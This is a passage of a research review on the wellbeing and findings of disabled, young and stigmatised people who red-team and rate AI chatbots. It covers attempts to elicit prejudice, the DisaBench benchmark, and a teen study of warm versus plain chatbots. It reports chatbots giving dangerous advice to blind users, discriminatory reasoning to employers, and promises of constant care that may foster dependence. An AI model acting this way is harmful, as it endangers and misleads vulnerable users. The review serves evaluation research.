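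The participants had studied at what Koreans disparagingly call *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area. Graduates of these universities face prejudice in hiring, dating and marriage. The researchers advertised on two online forums, with a warning about offensive content, and 117 people volunteered. Each described past discomfort about the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire on trauma symptoms. Seven reported signs such as disturbed sleep, numbness or being constantly on guard, so the researchers excluded them and gave them information about counselling. They chose 20 people aged 19 to 38, at least nine of them still undergraduates.

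Each person joined a video call of two to two and a half hours and was paid $38. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot express prejudice against people like themselves, and judged the replies. They counted 52 of 82 attempts as successes. They answered the same psychological questionnaires just before and just after the task.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
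|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by the stereotype) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group and one's place in it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | 0.08 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The last two follow from the published test statistics. If the changes in distress followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people ended the task more distressed than they began it. The effect size doesn't show how many points their distress changed on the 0-to-100 scale.

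The fall in collective self-esteem only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of ten comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The finding of no change in individual self-esteem is also uncertain, because the average fell slightly and, with only 20 people, the study could not rule out a fall as large as the one in collective self-esteem.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt ashamed or drained, or feared that their future would turn out badly. One participant said that hearing such things from an AI felt like hearing them from the whole world, because the model had learned from what people write. Testers can be distressed even when the model behaves well. Another participant's attacks all failed, but they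 still felt ashamed after spending the session trying to get a chatbot to agree that people like them were inferior.

Yet most participants viewed the session positively and wanted to take part again. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Participants said they were proud of outwitting the chatbot and felt they were protecting others, and some had rarely had a safe place to talk about the prejudice. Several felt hurt and proud at once. These accounts call for some caution because the participants had volunteered after reading a warning, had been told their work would make AI safer, and were giving their opinions to the researchers who ran the session.

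The study also had no comparison group. Anyone might feel worse after 45 minutes of hard, frustrating work, or after reading insults about a group they don't belong to, and answering questions about stigma twice might bring stigma to mind. Kim and colleagues did not follow participants over time, so we don't know how long the distress lasted.

None of the 20 participants took part as a child, an older adult or a disabled person, so the effect sizes don't transfer to those groups. The finding that one short session can upset adults who have passed a trauma screen and agreed to the risk plausibly does transfer. It transfers best to similar tasks, such as a disabled adult prompting a model to produce contemptuous text about disabled people. Checking cooking instructions for dangerous advice is quite different, because nobody has to elicit insults. For children, the study mostly just supports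 caution, since a ten-year-old who half-believes a chatbot's assessment of their prospects has much less evidence to set against it than an adult would.

### When protection removes the evidence

Distress can change the labels as well as hurt the person giving them. Many of the Korean participants struggled with replies that presented a stereotype as statistics. They felt hurt, told themselves to be objective, and marked the replies safe. A reply that harms people by persuading them that they are inferior may also persuade the tester, who is then less able to report the harm.

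Screening protects the applicants most likely to suffer, but it also removes the people whose reactions matter most in a test of emotional harm. For example, a chatbot might feed health anxiety by listing ever rarer diseases. Testers without anxiety may find it a little dramatic, and a careful ethics board would tell the researchers to exclude the anxious people whom the chatbot would keep awake all night.

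The size of the bias depends on how many people the screen removes. The KAIST screen removed seven of 117 applicants, or 6%, and a quarter of the 20 who took part had worrying reactions. If a quarter of all eligible applicants and all seven excluded applicants would have reacted that way, the true figure would be 29%, only slightly above 25%. In a population where 30% had symptoms that the screen excludes people for, the same calculation gives nearly half. In both cases, the test would entirely miss the most severe reactions, which a safety test is meant to find.

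Screening can also exclude the wrong people. A score on any item in one part of the trauma questionnaire was enough to exclude someone, and those items covered disturbed sleep. That rule may have worked well for Koreans in their twenties, but among older adults or people with chronic pain, it might exclude many who sleep badly for reasons unrelated to trauma.

People who are more sensitive to bias may make better red-teamers. In the Korean study, more sensitive participants tended to have more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. The study had only 20 participants, so the true correlation could be almost anywhere from slight to strong. Participants also judged their own success, so the more sensitive ones may have called more replies harmful, and the correlation doesn't show whether those judgments were valid.

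Screening does much less damage when the harm is a matter of fact. A blind cook with no history of trauma can spot the hot-pan advice as well as one with such a history. The trade-off is sharpest when the harm is a person's own reaction, such as shame, panic or despair.

Exclusion also harms people directly. It denies them paid work and a say in products they use, and it leaves others like them with a model that nobody like them has tested. Some of the Korean volunteers clearly benefited from taking part, and the seven who were turned away might have too. The Declaration of Helsinki and the disability committee both give researchers reason to weigh the harm of exclusion. The counter-argument is that the participant bears the harm of taking part while much of the benefit goes to strangers. If an adult understands that and still wants to go ahead, overriding their choice for their own good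 is hard to defend unless the danger is acute. A child cannot make that choice, and a parent should not make it for them.

Researchers can often avoid the choice by screening people for each task instead of for the whole project. Someone with a history of self-harm might stay out of sessions that try to draw harmful replies on that subject from a model, yet help to write the test scenarios, describe replies that hurt them in the past, or judge a few selected replies with support available. The developer would still learn from their experience but would miss their first reaction to an unseen reply.

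### Which safeguards work?

Nobody has measured the separate effects of the safeguards in the Korean study. The meditation break and the debriefing came after the second questionnaire, so the results cannot show whether either helped. The distress in the table occurred despite the screening, the warnings, the 45-minute limit and observers trained in counselling.

A cap on session length is an easy way to limit exposure, but the work can still do harm within the limit, and most of the Korean participants found their sessions too short. Someone who tires easily may need three 15-minute sessions, while someone else may prefer a single 45-minute one. The cap should therefore set a maximum rather than a fixed length, and evaluators should get a break whenever they ask.

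The right to skip a category of content is probably the most useful protection for individuals, because it lets them avoid what they know will hurt them. But skipping distorts the ratings in the same way as screening. If four out of ten people would find a reply harmful, but three of those four skip it, the recorded share of "harmful" labels falls from 40% to 14%. Researchers should never record a skip as "safe", and they should publish how often people skipped each category, since a high rate may itself be a warning.

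Paying people whether or not they finish gives them a real right to stop. The KAIST team promised full payment to anyone who left early, and one participant ended the task ten minutes early. PRISM did not pay for unfinished stages, which gives a distressed person a reason to carry on. The pressure is greatest on those who most need the money.

Debriefing matters most where an evaluator may believe what the model wrote. A child who has got a chatbot to call them stupid needs an adult to explain that the insult was not based on any knowledge of them. Kim and colleagues make two sensible but untested suggestions. One is to give part of that explanation beforehand, by teaching evaluators how models come to produce biased text. The other is to count good replies as achievements, so that nobody has to elicit an insult to succeed.

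*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats red-teamers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety and looks for protections used by actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Not all of these will carry over to red-teaming. Content moderators can view disturbing images in greyscale, which reduces the strain without impairing their judgment, though heavy blurring makes risks harder to assess. Text has no obvious equivalent, because an evaluator has to read an insult to judge it.

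Staff can demand counselling from an employer. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only what the organisers choose to provide, and distress that surfaces a week later may be nobody's responsibility. The Korean participants had a week's access to contact details for free counselling. An organiser who recruits through a school or care home could do better by naming someone there to check on the evaluators afterwards, as long as that person didn't persuade them to take part.

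## What do disabled evaluators find that others miss?

Testing chatbots takes disabled people's time and can upset them. This is easier to justify if they report harms that other people overlook, as the hot-pan advice suggests they do. But one example is not enough to establish how often this happens, or whether other raters would have missed the danger.

Some of what disabled people know is practical. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes blind people who asked AI tools for help with computer problems, mentioned that they were blind, and still got instructions such as "click the green button". A sighted rater could find the green button on the screen and mark the answer correct. Wrong answers also waste more of blind users' time. A blind person may have to work through the whole page with a screen reader to learn that a button isn't there, which a sighted person can often see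 at once, so a sighted rater who noticed the mistake might still underestimate the harm.

### Stereotypes that few people called toxic

Other harms build up over many replies. *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) describes 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled adults tested a chatbot for Google. Most groups had three members. A moderator asked the chatbot for a story about a disabled person, for example doing their job or meeting friends. The group then discussed the reply and steered the rest of the conversation. The researchers paid each participant $450 for about three hours.

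In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. When a group asked why a character, Tom, couldn't play basketball, the chatbot said it was because he was in a wheelchair. Participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport.

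Disabled participants seldom called the chatbot's replies toxic or offensive, even when they objected to them. "I'm not offended by it, I just don't think it's constructive," one said. They objected that the disabled characters in its stories were passive, lonely or desperate for a cure, or that the chatbot praised them extravagantly for ordinary things. They called this praise "inspiration porn", a common term for stories that use disabled people to make others feel good. They recognised these themes from the news and from their own lives. One wheelchair user compared the stories to being pushed out of the way by strangers in grocery stores.

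The participants were often reacting to a pattern across replies, such as repeated stories about a sad man in a wheelchair. One such story might be reasonable, so an annotator who sees each reply in isolation could easily mark them all as safe.

Even disabled raters may record few of the harms they notice if the rating form asks only about toxicity. After the sessions, participants filled in a survey that asked whether replies from other groups were toxic, hateful, insulting, misinformed or stereotypical. They suggested 33 further terms, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy".

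Gadiraju and colleagues used the survey ratings to prompt reflection and did not analyse them, so the study gives no count of harmful replies. Some participants excused the chatbot because they expected little from AI, which could lead them to under-report harm. The groups included only disabled participants, so the study cannot show what non-disabled people would have missed.

### How DisaBench looks for quiet harms

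Kim and colleagues designed *DisaBench* at Microsoft to find harms like these. They began with five online workshops, in which more than 100 disabled people from an employee network described how AI models had failed them. In later working sessions, red-teamers and disabled contributors turned these accounts into twelve categories of harm. The disabled contributors could veto any category they did not recognise as a real harm, even if it was easy to measure.

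The categories include physical danger, pity, advice to hide a disability, and erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant). Another, which a hate-speech checklist would not cover, is "digital strain", meaning replies so long or so inconsistently formatted that they overload people who process text differently.

The team wrote 175 prompts, 94 adversarial and 81 everyday. Some of the adversarial techniques came from the workshops, where participants had noticed, for example, that a model might give an employer discriminatory reasoning that it would avoid when a disabled person asked directly. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4 each answered every prompt, producing 525 replies. Four annotators with lived experience of mobility impairment, neurodivergence, mental illness or low vision labelled the replies, with two assigned to each.

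Everyday prompts drew harmful answers 13.9% of the time. One of these prompts comes from a person who feels unsafe leaving the house and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A rater checking for helpfulness might give a thorough list full marks because it is what the user asked for. Someone who has lived with agoraphobia is more likely to see that the list reinforces the fear. Half of the everyday prompts on reinforcing mental-health problems drew harmful answers, although the whole benchmark has only 12 prompts in that category.

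Kim and colleagues also ran two automated filters on the replies. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of those the annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. Developers can't rely on such filters to catch these harms. But the filters mainly target overt abuse, so their failure doesn't show whether a careful non-disabled person would have done better.

The annotators often disagreed, with a mean kappa of 0.31 for the replies. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for erasure (0.18) and pity (0.09). Lived experience seems to produce more agreement about a burn than about whether a compliment is pitying. Kim and colleagues argue that the low agreement on pity reflects real disagreement among disabled people rather than vague guidelines, because the same guidelines produced agreement elsewhere. That is plausible, but the guidelines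 could be clear about burns and still vague about pity. The two lowest figures also come from just 33 and 30 replies.

When the annotators rated the prompts themselves, each gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability. They may have known more about those harms or felt them more keenly, but four people are too few to tell. This finding is also hard to reconcile with another, that the annotators ranked the categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. With twelve categories, a correlation that high allows little more than two adjacent categories to swap places. The two analyses may have grouped the prompts differently.

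If people notice most in the areas they know, the make-up of the panel affects which harms a benchmark records. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their team had no direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing. They reported a harm rate of 30% for prompts about hearing and speech, and 37.3% for prompts about vision. Deaf annotators might have identified more harms related to hearing and speech, or rejected some of those recorded. *AccessEval* (2025), which scores models with automated measures, found the worst results for disabilities affecting hearing, speech and mobility. The two projects used different prompts, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with who or what did the judging.

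### One person decided almost half of the harmful labels

*DisaBench* reports that 23.6% of 525 replies were harmful. The two annotators agreed on 382 replies and labelled 17.5% of them (about 67) harmful. They disagreed on the other 143. A fifth rater, who had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability, settled those disagreements, labelling 57 replies harmful and 86 safe. The fifth rater therefore decided 57 of the 124 harmful labels, or 46%.

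Other ways of treating the disputes would have given very different results:

| Treatment of the 143 disputed replies | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Count them all as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

In every dispute, one disabled annotator had called the reply harmful and another had called it safe, so the fifth rater always agreed with one of them. The 86 "safe" rulings are more awkward for a benchmark built on lived experience, because in each one a person without a disability overruled a disabled annotator who had reported harm. The ruling may have been right if the other annotator was the one who knew the disability in question, but if the objector was, the process discarded the knowledge that Kim and colleagues had set out to collect.

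Kim and colleagues write that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the harm, and they take this as support for using people with lived experience. The support is weak because of how the comparison was made. The fifth rater called 40% of the 143 disputed replies harmful, while the annotators' rate was exactly 50% because a reply counted as disputed when its two annotators disagreed. Across all 525 replies, the annotators used the "harmful" label 26% of the time, so another disabled annotator might well have flagged fewer than half of the disputed ones too. A fairer test would give the disputed replies to several new judges, some with relevant disabilities and some without. Kim and colleagues recommend using more than one adjudicator in future.

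Of the three models, Llama produced the most harmful replies and Phi-4, Microsoft's own model, the fewest, both with and without the adjudicated labels. All three authors work for Microsoft and served as annotators, but the annotators did not know which model had written which reply. The benchmark is therefore more trustworthy for comparing these models than for estimating how often any of them harms disabled people.

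Kim and colleagues plan to publish the prompts and replies but keep the annotations private to protect the annotators, so outsiders will not be able to examine the disputes. The concern is reasonable, since there were few annotators and the paper names some of them. A full record could reveal what a particular person finds hurtful about their own condition. But without it, nobody else can check the 23.6% or find out whose objections the fifth rater dismissed. Publishing only the number of "harmful" votes for each reply, along with the final ruling, would expose much less about individuals and still let other researchers study the disagreement.

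The team also decided not to release an AI judge, so a developer who wants to score a new model will have to recruit disabled annotators. This fits the project's aims, but with agreement this low, two developers could get different scores for the same model just because they hired different people.

### Do non-disabled people miss ableism?

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to rate the same set of social media comments from 1 to 10. Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 were not.

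On average, disabled people rated the toxicity of the ableist comments at 7.07 and non-disabled people rated it at 6.01. The two groups gave the other comments almost the same score (2.55 and 2.44), so the disabled raters were not harsher in general. The non-disabled raters also noticed the ableism, scoring the ableist comments far above the rest, but they thought these comments were less severe than the disabled raters did.

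The researchers had collected many of the comments from posts in which disabled people complained about ableism, so it is unsurprising that disabled raters found them worse. Harm is also usually easier to notice in a rude comment than in a cooking tip that sounds helpful. The gap between the groups could be larger for chatbot replies that require practical knowledge to judge, but this study did not test any.

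AI models did worse than the non-disabled raters on some comments. When a commenter told an autistic person to consider autism a gift because it "makes you smart", disabled people rated the toxicity at 9.67 and GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. Models also overestimated harm. One comment explained that a particular word is a slur that hurts people with dwarfism. Disabled raters scored its ableism at 1.33, but Claude gave it 6.6. A moderation system that made this mistake could remove disabled people's own warnings about abuse.

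The reasons people gave were often more informative than their scores. In response to a commenter's claim that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines, Claude wrote vaguely about a misunderstanding of disability. A disabled participant identified the commenter's mistake by explaining that many legally blind people still have some sight. An annotation form that collects only a number would not record that explanation.

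### Newer models and a second country

The models in that study date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) gave 100 of the comments to 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India. They gave the same comments to newer versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, and to Llama 3.1, which the first study had also used. The table shows the average toxicity scores for the ableist comments.

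| Rater | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled Americans | 7.07 | 6.55 |
| Non-disabled Americans | 6.01 | not included |
| Disabled Indians | not included | 7.13 |
| GPT-4 models | 6.28 | 7.57 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 8.34 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 7.19 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.06 |

The follow-up used fewer comments and a scale that started at 0 instead of 1, so small differences between the columns mean little, but Gemini's rise of three points is too large to dismiss on those grounds. All four models scored toxicity lower than disabled Americans did in the first study and higher in the follow-up. Llama's average hardly changed, so it ended up higher mainly because the Americans' average was lower in the follow-up. On a separate scale for ableism, all four American models in the follow-up gave higher scores than both groups of disabled people did. A claim that AI underestimates ableism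 can therefore go out of date within one generation of models, and companies have since replaced the models in the follow-up too.

The two groups of disabled people also disagreed with each other. Americans gave the comment "It's amazing how positive you are!" an ableism score of 5.28, and Indians gave it 1.63. Many Indian participants took such remarks as sincere encouragement, while Americans found them condescending. Indians gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" a score of 8.13, and one explained that such comments make disabled people wonder whether their partner stays out of pity. Americans gave it 0.67 because it could be said to anyone.

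Only three to five people rated each comment, so each comment's score is uncertain, but the written explanations show the same pattern. A developer who consulted only disabled Americans might teach a model to object to compliments that many disabled Indians welcome and to overlook a question that hurts them.

Disabled Indians gave similar scores to comments in English and in Hindi, but the American models rated the Hindi versions as less toxic. Their average toxicity score for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 in English to 3.17 in Hindi. Disabled people found some remarks kinder in casual Hindi because it suggested the speaker was a close friend, while several models treated the casual form as more disrespectful. A panel that spoke only English could not catch these errors, even if its members were disabled.

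### Common sense for whom?

Disabled people can also find faults in the tests developers use to measure their models. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) examined 900 questions, 300 from each of three popular tests of common-sense reasoning. They looked for official answers that would be impossible or extremely unlikely for someone with autism, a vision impairment or long COVID. One question asks what a person avoids by eating a light breakfast before work. The official answer is a full stomach, but someone with long COVID might be more worried about indigestion. A model that learns to give the official answers may learn to answer as if nobody were disabled.

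Disabled annotators flagged about 15% of the questions as having this problem, counting any question that at least one annotator with the relevant disability flagged. Each disability had two such annotators, and no pair agreed on flagging more than 2% of the questions in any test. Kappas for agreement within each pair ranged from slightly below zero to 0.29. The 15% is therefore best understood as the share of questions that deserve a second look.

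The five annotators all co-wrote the study, and the vision-impaired ones could correct their sight with glasses in most situations. Halevy and colleagues suggest that these annotators agreed so little because each had problems only in particular activities, such as swimming. Someone who can't see well only when swimming without glasses doesn't know what a blind person knows about frying an egg, although a form might record both as having a vision impairment. A diagnosis is a rough guide to what an evaluator knows, and some autism researchers have tried weighting annotators by their attitudes.

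Halevy and colleagues also asked three AI models, including GPT-5, to flag the same questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on flagged questions and its accuracy on unflagged ones, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored between 41% and 59%, depending on the test and the disability. The models therefore failed to reproduce the disabled annotators' judgments, but those annotators barely agreed with each other, so a model had little chance of a high score.

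### When disabled readers preferred the AI

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) found that disabled people did not prefer other disabled people's explanations of ableism to an AI model's. This is evidence against the idea that only disabled people can recognise and explain ableism. They used GPT-4o to write seven short stories, each about a person with a different kind of disability. In one, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". In the first stage, 110 disabled people marked any ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o did the same separately.

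The researchers then showed both versions to just over 100 other disabled people. On average, these readers agreed with 72.3% of the judgments in each version. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's version, 23.4% preferred the human one, and the rest had no preference. Readers liked the AI version's clarity and consistency. Many found the human version more perceptive about disabled people's lives, but wordy, with corrections that didn't always fit the explanations.

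However, the "human" version differed somewhat from what disabled people had written. Smith and colleagues had told the annotators to write like a spell checker and to avoid "I" and personal anecdotes. GPT-4o then drafted a summary of several people's comments, and the researchers edited it to restore the original wording. Combining the comments could easily have produced the inconsistencies that readers disliked. The instructions also excluded the personal detail that participants in the earlier American study had wanted from AI explanations. Readers believed that both versions came from AI, so they couldn't give the human one credit for experience.

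Agreeing with an explanation is also easier than finding the problem unaided. One autistic reader saw nothing ableist in the story at first but agreed with some of the AI's notes after reading them, so the 72.3% partly reflects persuasion. Because readers mainly judged the phrases that each version had highlighted, a harm that both versions missed would hardly have affected the scores.

Even so, the result counts against the strongest claim for lived experience. Published style guides already describe familiar kinds of ableist language, and a model can apply that knowledge well enough to satisfy many disabled readers. Using a model for routine explanations could spare disabled people from repeating the same points. The result is much weaker evidence about harms that nobody has yet described, such as those of a new voice interface. Disabled evaluators are also still needed, because Smith and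 colleagues could only learn that the AI's explanations were acceptable by asking disabled people.

### The disabilities that researchers rarely sample

The evidence comes from a fairly narrow range of disabled people. Google's focus groups included 20 blind participants but only two Deaf people and one non-verbal person. Phutane and colleagues recruited native-level English speakers through a crowdwork platform, which would exclude many Deaf signers. Everyone in the study by Smith and colleagues had a degree and some training in disability or diversity. The study included people with intellectual or learning disabilities, but a degree requirement excludes most people with an intellectual disability.

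People with dementia, people with severe intellectual disabilities and people who do not speak are almost absent from these studies. Most of the tasks require fluent reading and writing, though researchers can adapt them, as they did when people with intellectual disabilities chose between simplified texts. Findings about one group are also poor evidence about another. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri reviewed the wider research on how algorithms harm disabled people and found that most of it deals with a single system or a single disability community.

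Broad categories can hide gaps in who is represented. Kim and colleagues list low vision among their annotators' disabilities but do not mention blindness, so perhaps no blind person labelled the replies about frying an egg.

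## How do children, teenagers and older adults judge chatbots?

Age can give evaluators knowledge that others lack, but it can also make a harm harder to recognise. A blind adult who rejects the hot-pan advice has usually spent years in kitchens, whereas a 13-year-old who asks a chatbot about a falling-out has had few friendships to compare it with, and an 80-year-old may never have used a chatbot. A young or old evaluator can therefore like a reply, sincerely call it safe, and still be harmed by it.

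### Teenagers who tried to break AI

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, ran two-hour workshops with 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Auditing means trying many inputs on a system to learn how it behaves. Here it overlapped with red-teaming, because the teenagers were asked to "break" the AI by getting it to produce something they thought was wrong, disagreed with or considered harmful. They tested an image generator, Google's image search and the suggestions in Google's search bar, but not a chatbot, and noted their attempts on a worksheet.

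Hobbies helped the teenagers notice errors. One girl who crocheted asked for pictures of crocheted garments and saw that the stitches made no sense. People who crochet can work out a pattern by looking at the stitches, so to her this was a factual error. Another girl knew a lot about sharks and noticed that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Two girls at separate tables tried "brain rot", slang for mindless online content, one of them because only people her age used the term. Another teenager entered "transgender woman" expecting certain stereotypes. They didn't appear, but she noticed a different bias because the generator produced someone she described as "aryan".

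Some of these faults, such as a bad picture of a scarf, do little harm, but the same kind of knowledge could matter more in a chatbot. If teenagers have a new slang term for self-harm, a model may fail to detect that someone using it needs help, and an adult annotator who doesn't know the term may miss it too.

The teenagers claimed to have broken the AI in 32 worksheet entries, and the researchers agreed every time, which suggests that the teenagers raised few false alarms. But this figure doesn't count any faults they missed, and adults' agreement is an odd test of knowledge that adults are supposed to lack. No adults did the same task, so the study cannot show which faults only a teenager would have found.

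At first the teenagers paid little attention to prejudice. Halfway through, the researchers gave a 15-minute lesson on biased AI, with examples such as an image search for "secretary" that showed mostly white women. The teenagers then repeated the task for about half as long, and their inputs changed sharply:

| Type of input | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Social identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11% | 48% |
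| Controversial topics | 29% | 14% |
| Imaginary scenes | 20% | 14% |
| Fact checks | 17% | 5% |

The teenagers may have learned from the lesson to see a harm they had missed, or they may have learned what the researchers were hoping for. Only one had named bias as a danger at the start, and she cited an example that the same team had shown her more than six months earlier. As the teenagers paid more attention to identity, they also checked fewer facts. Solyst and colleagues warn that this kind of support can narrow what young people look for, which is a drawback if they are invited to find harms that adults haven't thought of.

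The sample was also unusual, since 15 of the 17 were girls and most had studied computing or robotics. The researchers told them not to enter anything inappropriate for school, a sensible rule that also kept them away from sexual content and self-harm. They earned $10 an hour, far less than the disabled adults in Google's focus groups received for comparable work.

### Asking young people for rules

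In *Youth Voices on AI*, a much larger Australian project, young people contribute ideas instead of looking for faults. The Young and Resilient Research Centre at Western Sydney University planned to have 500 people aged 13 to 24 answer questions about generative AI online and rank one another's answers, in three rounds over five weeks. The project focuses on preventing child sexual exploitation, and its partners include Save the Children, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Anthropic.

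The centre originally scheduled the project for 2025. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the team spent that year designing and testing the method with the Commissioner's youth council, and the 500 were to take part in 2026. The centre does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

This method suits a subject on which children could never lawfully or safely attack a model. The team plans to turn the answers into a "Youth Constitution", whose principles a developer could use as written rules in training. But ranking favours ideas that many people share. If a deaf 13-year-old describes a danger that only deaf children face, the other participants may rank it low because they don't recognise it. The age range is also so wide that older participants' answers could obscure those of the youngest. If most of the 500 participants are over 18, the constitution will largely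 record what adults think, so the centre should publish results by age.

*Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, describes a similar exercise that has already finished in Canada. An assembly of 100 people aged 17 to 23 met in four cities and drew up proposals for governing AI. They did not rate any outputs, and almost everyone in that age range is an adult.

### A warm chatbot and a plain one

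In *I am here for you* (December 2025), Kim, Xie and Yang reported an experiment in which adolescents judged chatbot conversations directly. They recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with one parent. The adolescents were 13 on average, and nine in ten had used ChatGPT. 58% had used a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or character.

Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In the *relational* version, the chatbot writes in the first person, praises the pupil and promises support: "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the *transparent* version, the chatbot is still kind, but mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through. Both conversations end with the pupil deciding to speak to the group the next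 day.

The readers then chose the chatbot they preferred. Kim and colleagues left out people who wanted neither or weren't sure, which gave 66.8% of adolescents and 53.4% of parents choosing the relational style. Counting everyone who answered gives lower figures:

| Preference | Adolescents (284) | Parents (283) |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 169 (60%) | 141 (50%) |
| Transparent | 35 (12%) | 76 (27%) |
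| Both equally | 49 (17%) | 47 (17%) |
| Neither | 27 (10%) | 16 (6%) |
| Not sure | 4 (1%) | 3 (1%) |

Adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5. They found the relational one more human-like (4.03 versus 3.30), more emotionally close (3.62 versus 2.83) and somewhat more trustworthy (3.95 versus 3.64). The extra trust had little to do with accuracy, because neither conversation contained many claims that a reader could check.

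Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the relational and transparent chatbots similarly helpful, but adolescents may well have found the relational one more helpful. Its average helpfulness score was 4.29, compared with 3.88 for the transparent one. The gap between these raw averages is more than three times its standard error and wider than the gap for trust, which was statistically significant. The difference in helpfulness was not significant after adjustment for background characteristics.

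The pupil's words also differed between the two conversations. The pupil in the relational version has had an "awful" day and thanks the chatbot, while the pupil in the other has had a day that "wasn't good". Some readers may have preferred the relational chatbot because its pupil seemed more grateful. Readers also only saw a conversation, and they might like a promise of constant support less after hearing it for weeks.

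### Who preferred the warm one?

Parents answered questions about their child's friendships and family relationships, and the adolescents reported their own stress and anxiety. On the scales below, a score of 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
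| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships and more stress and anxiety. Their friendships were also weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. They seemed somewhat more isolated, but that difference could be due to chance. The groups did not clearly differ in parent-reported depressive symptoms.

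Most adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, including many with no particular difficulties, and those who preferred it were about as anxious as the average young person. The 35 who chose the transparent style were notably calm. This doesn't show that troubled teenagers are especially drawn to warm chatbots. Preference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety, so a developer could not use it to identify vulnerable users.

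The study also cannot show what causes what. Lonely adolescents may want a chatbot that offers company, or heavy use of such chatbots may have weakened their relationships. Kim and colleagues found that the main pattern held after they controlled for how much each adolescent used AI, although the link with stress weakened.

Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five scales. The differences were small but consistent with a survey in the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), in which 46% of American boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. The teenage auditors were nearly all girls, so a similar group of testers would underrepresent the users most drawn to this style.

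### Why a preference is not a judgment of safety

A lonely 12-year-old who says they prefer the relational chatbot is accurately reporting a preference, but a developer would be wrong to treat that preference as evidence that the chatbot is safe. The features that make the chatbot appealing, such as its constant availability and its claim to care, are also the ones most likely to make a lonely child depend on it.

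Training on these preferences could make a model use the relational style more often. Of the adolescents who chose one style over the other, 83% chose the relational one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to those choices would score the relational reply about 1.6 points higher. If the developer used the parents' choices instead, the relational reply would still score higher, but by only 0.6 points.

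The parents' choices don't measure safety either. Parents who preferred the transparent style often wanted children to be reminded that AI has no real feelings, which is a reasonable concern but not an observation of harm. Other parents wanted the relational style for children who were lonely or felt judged by their peers. The paper also describes the question put to parents inconsistently, in one place as a choice for their child and in another as a choice for their own use.

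Parents may also miss what a chatbot does for their child. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts in parenting and teenage forums on Reddit. Teenagers mentioned emotional support or companionship as a benefit of AI companions in 27% of their posts, but parents did so in only 5% of theirs. Both groups rarely mentioned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, although parents raised it somewhat more often. People who post on Reddit aren't typical parents or teenagers, but the gap on emotional support suggests many parents would judge a chatbot without knowing why their child uses it.

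The experiment did not measure dependence, so it doesn't establish that the relational style is worse. A lonely adolescent might gain enough confidence from it to talk to classmates. The same adolescent might find the transparent chatbot cold and move to a companion app with fewer safeguards. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the research, calls the evidence on mental health and emotional support underdeveloped and finds that outcomes depend heavily on a chatbot's design and purpose. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow adolescents for months and record their sleep, friendships and distress as well as their opinion of the chatbot.

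### Teenagers can describe dependence

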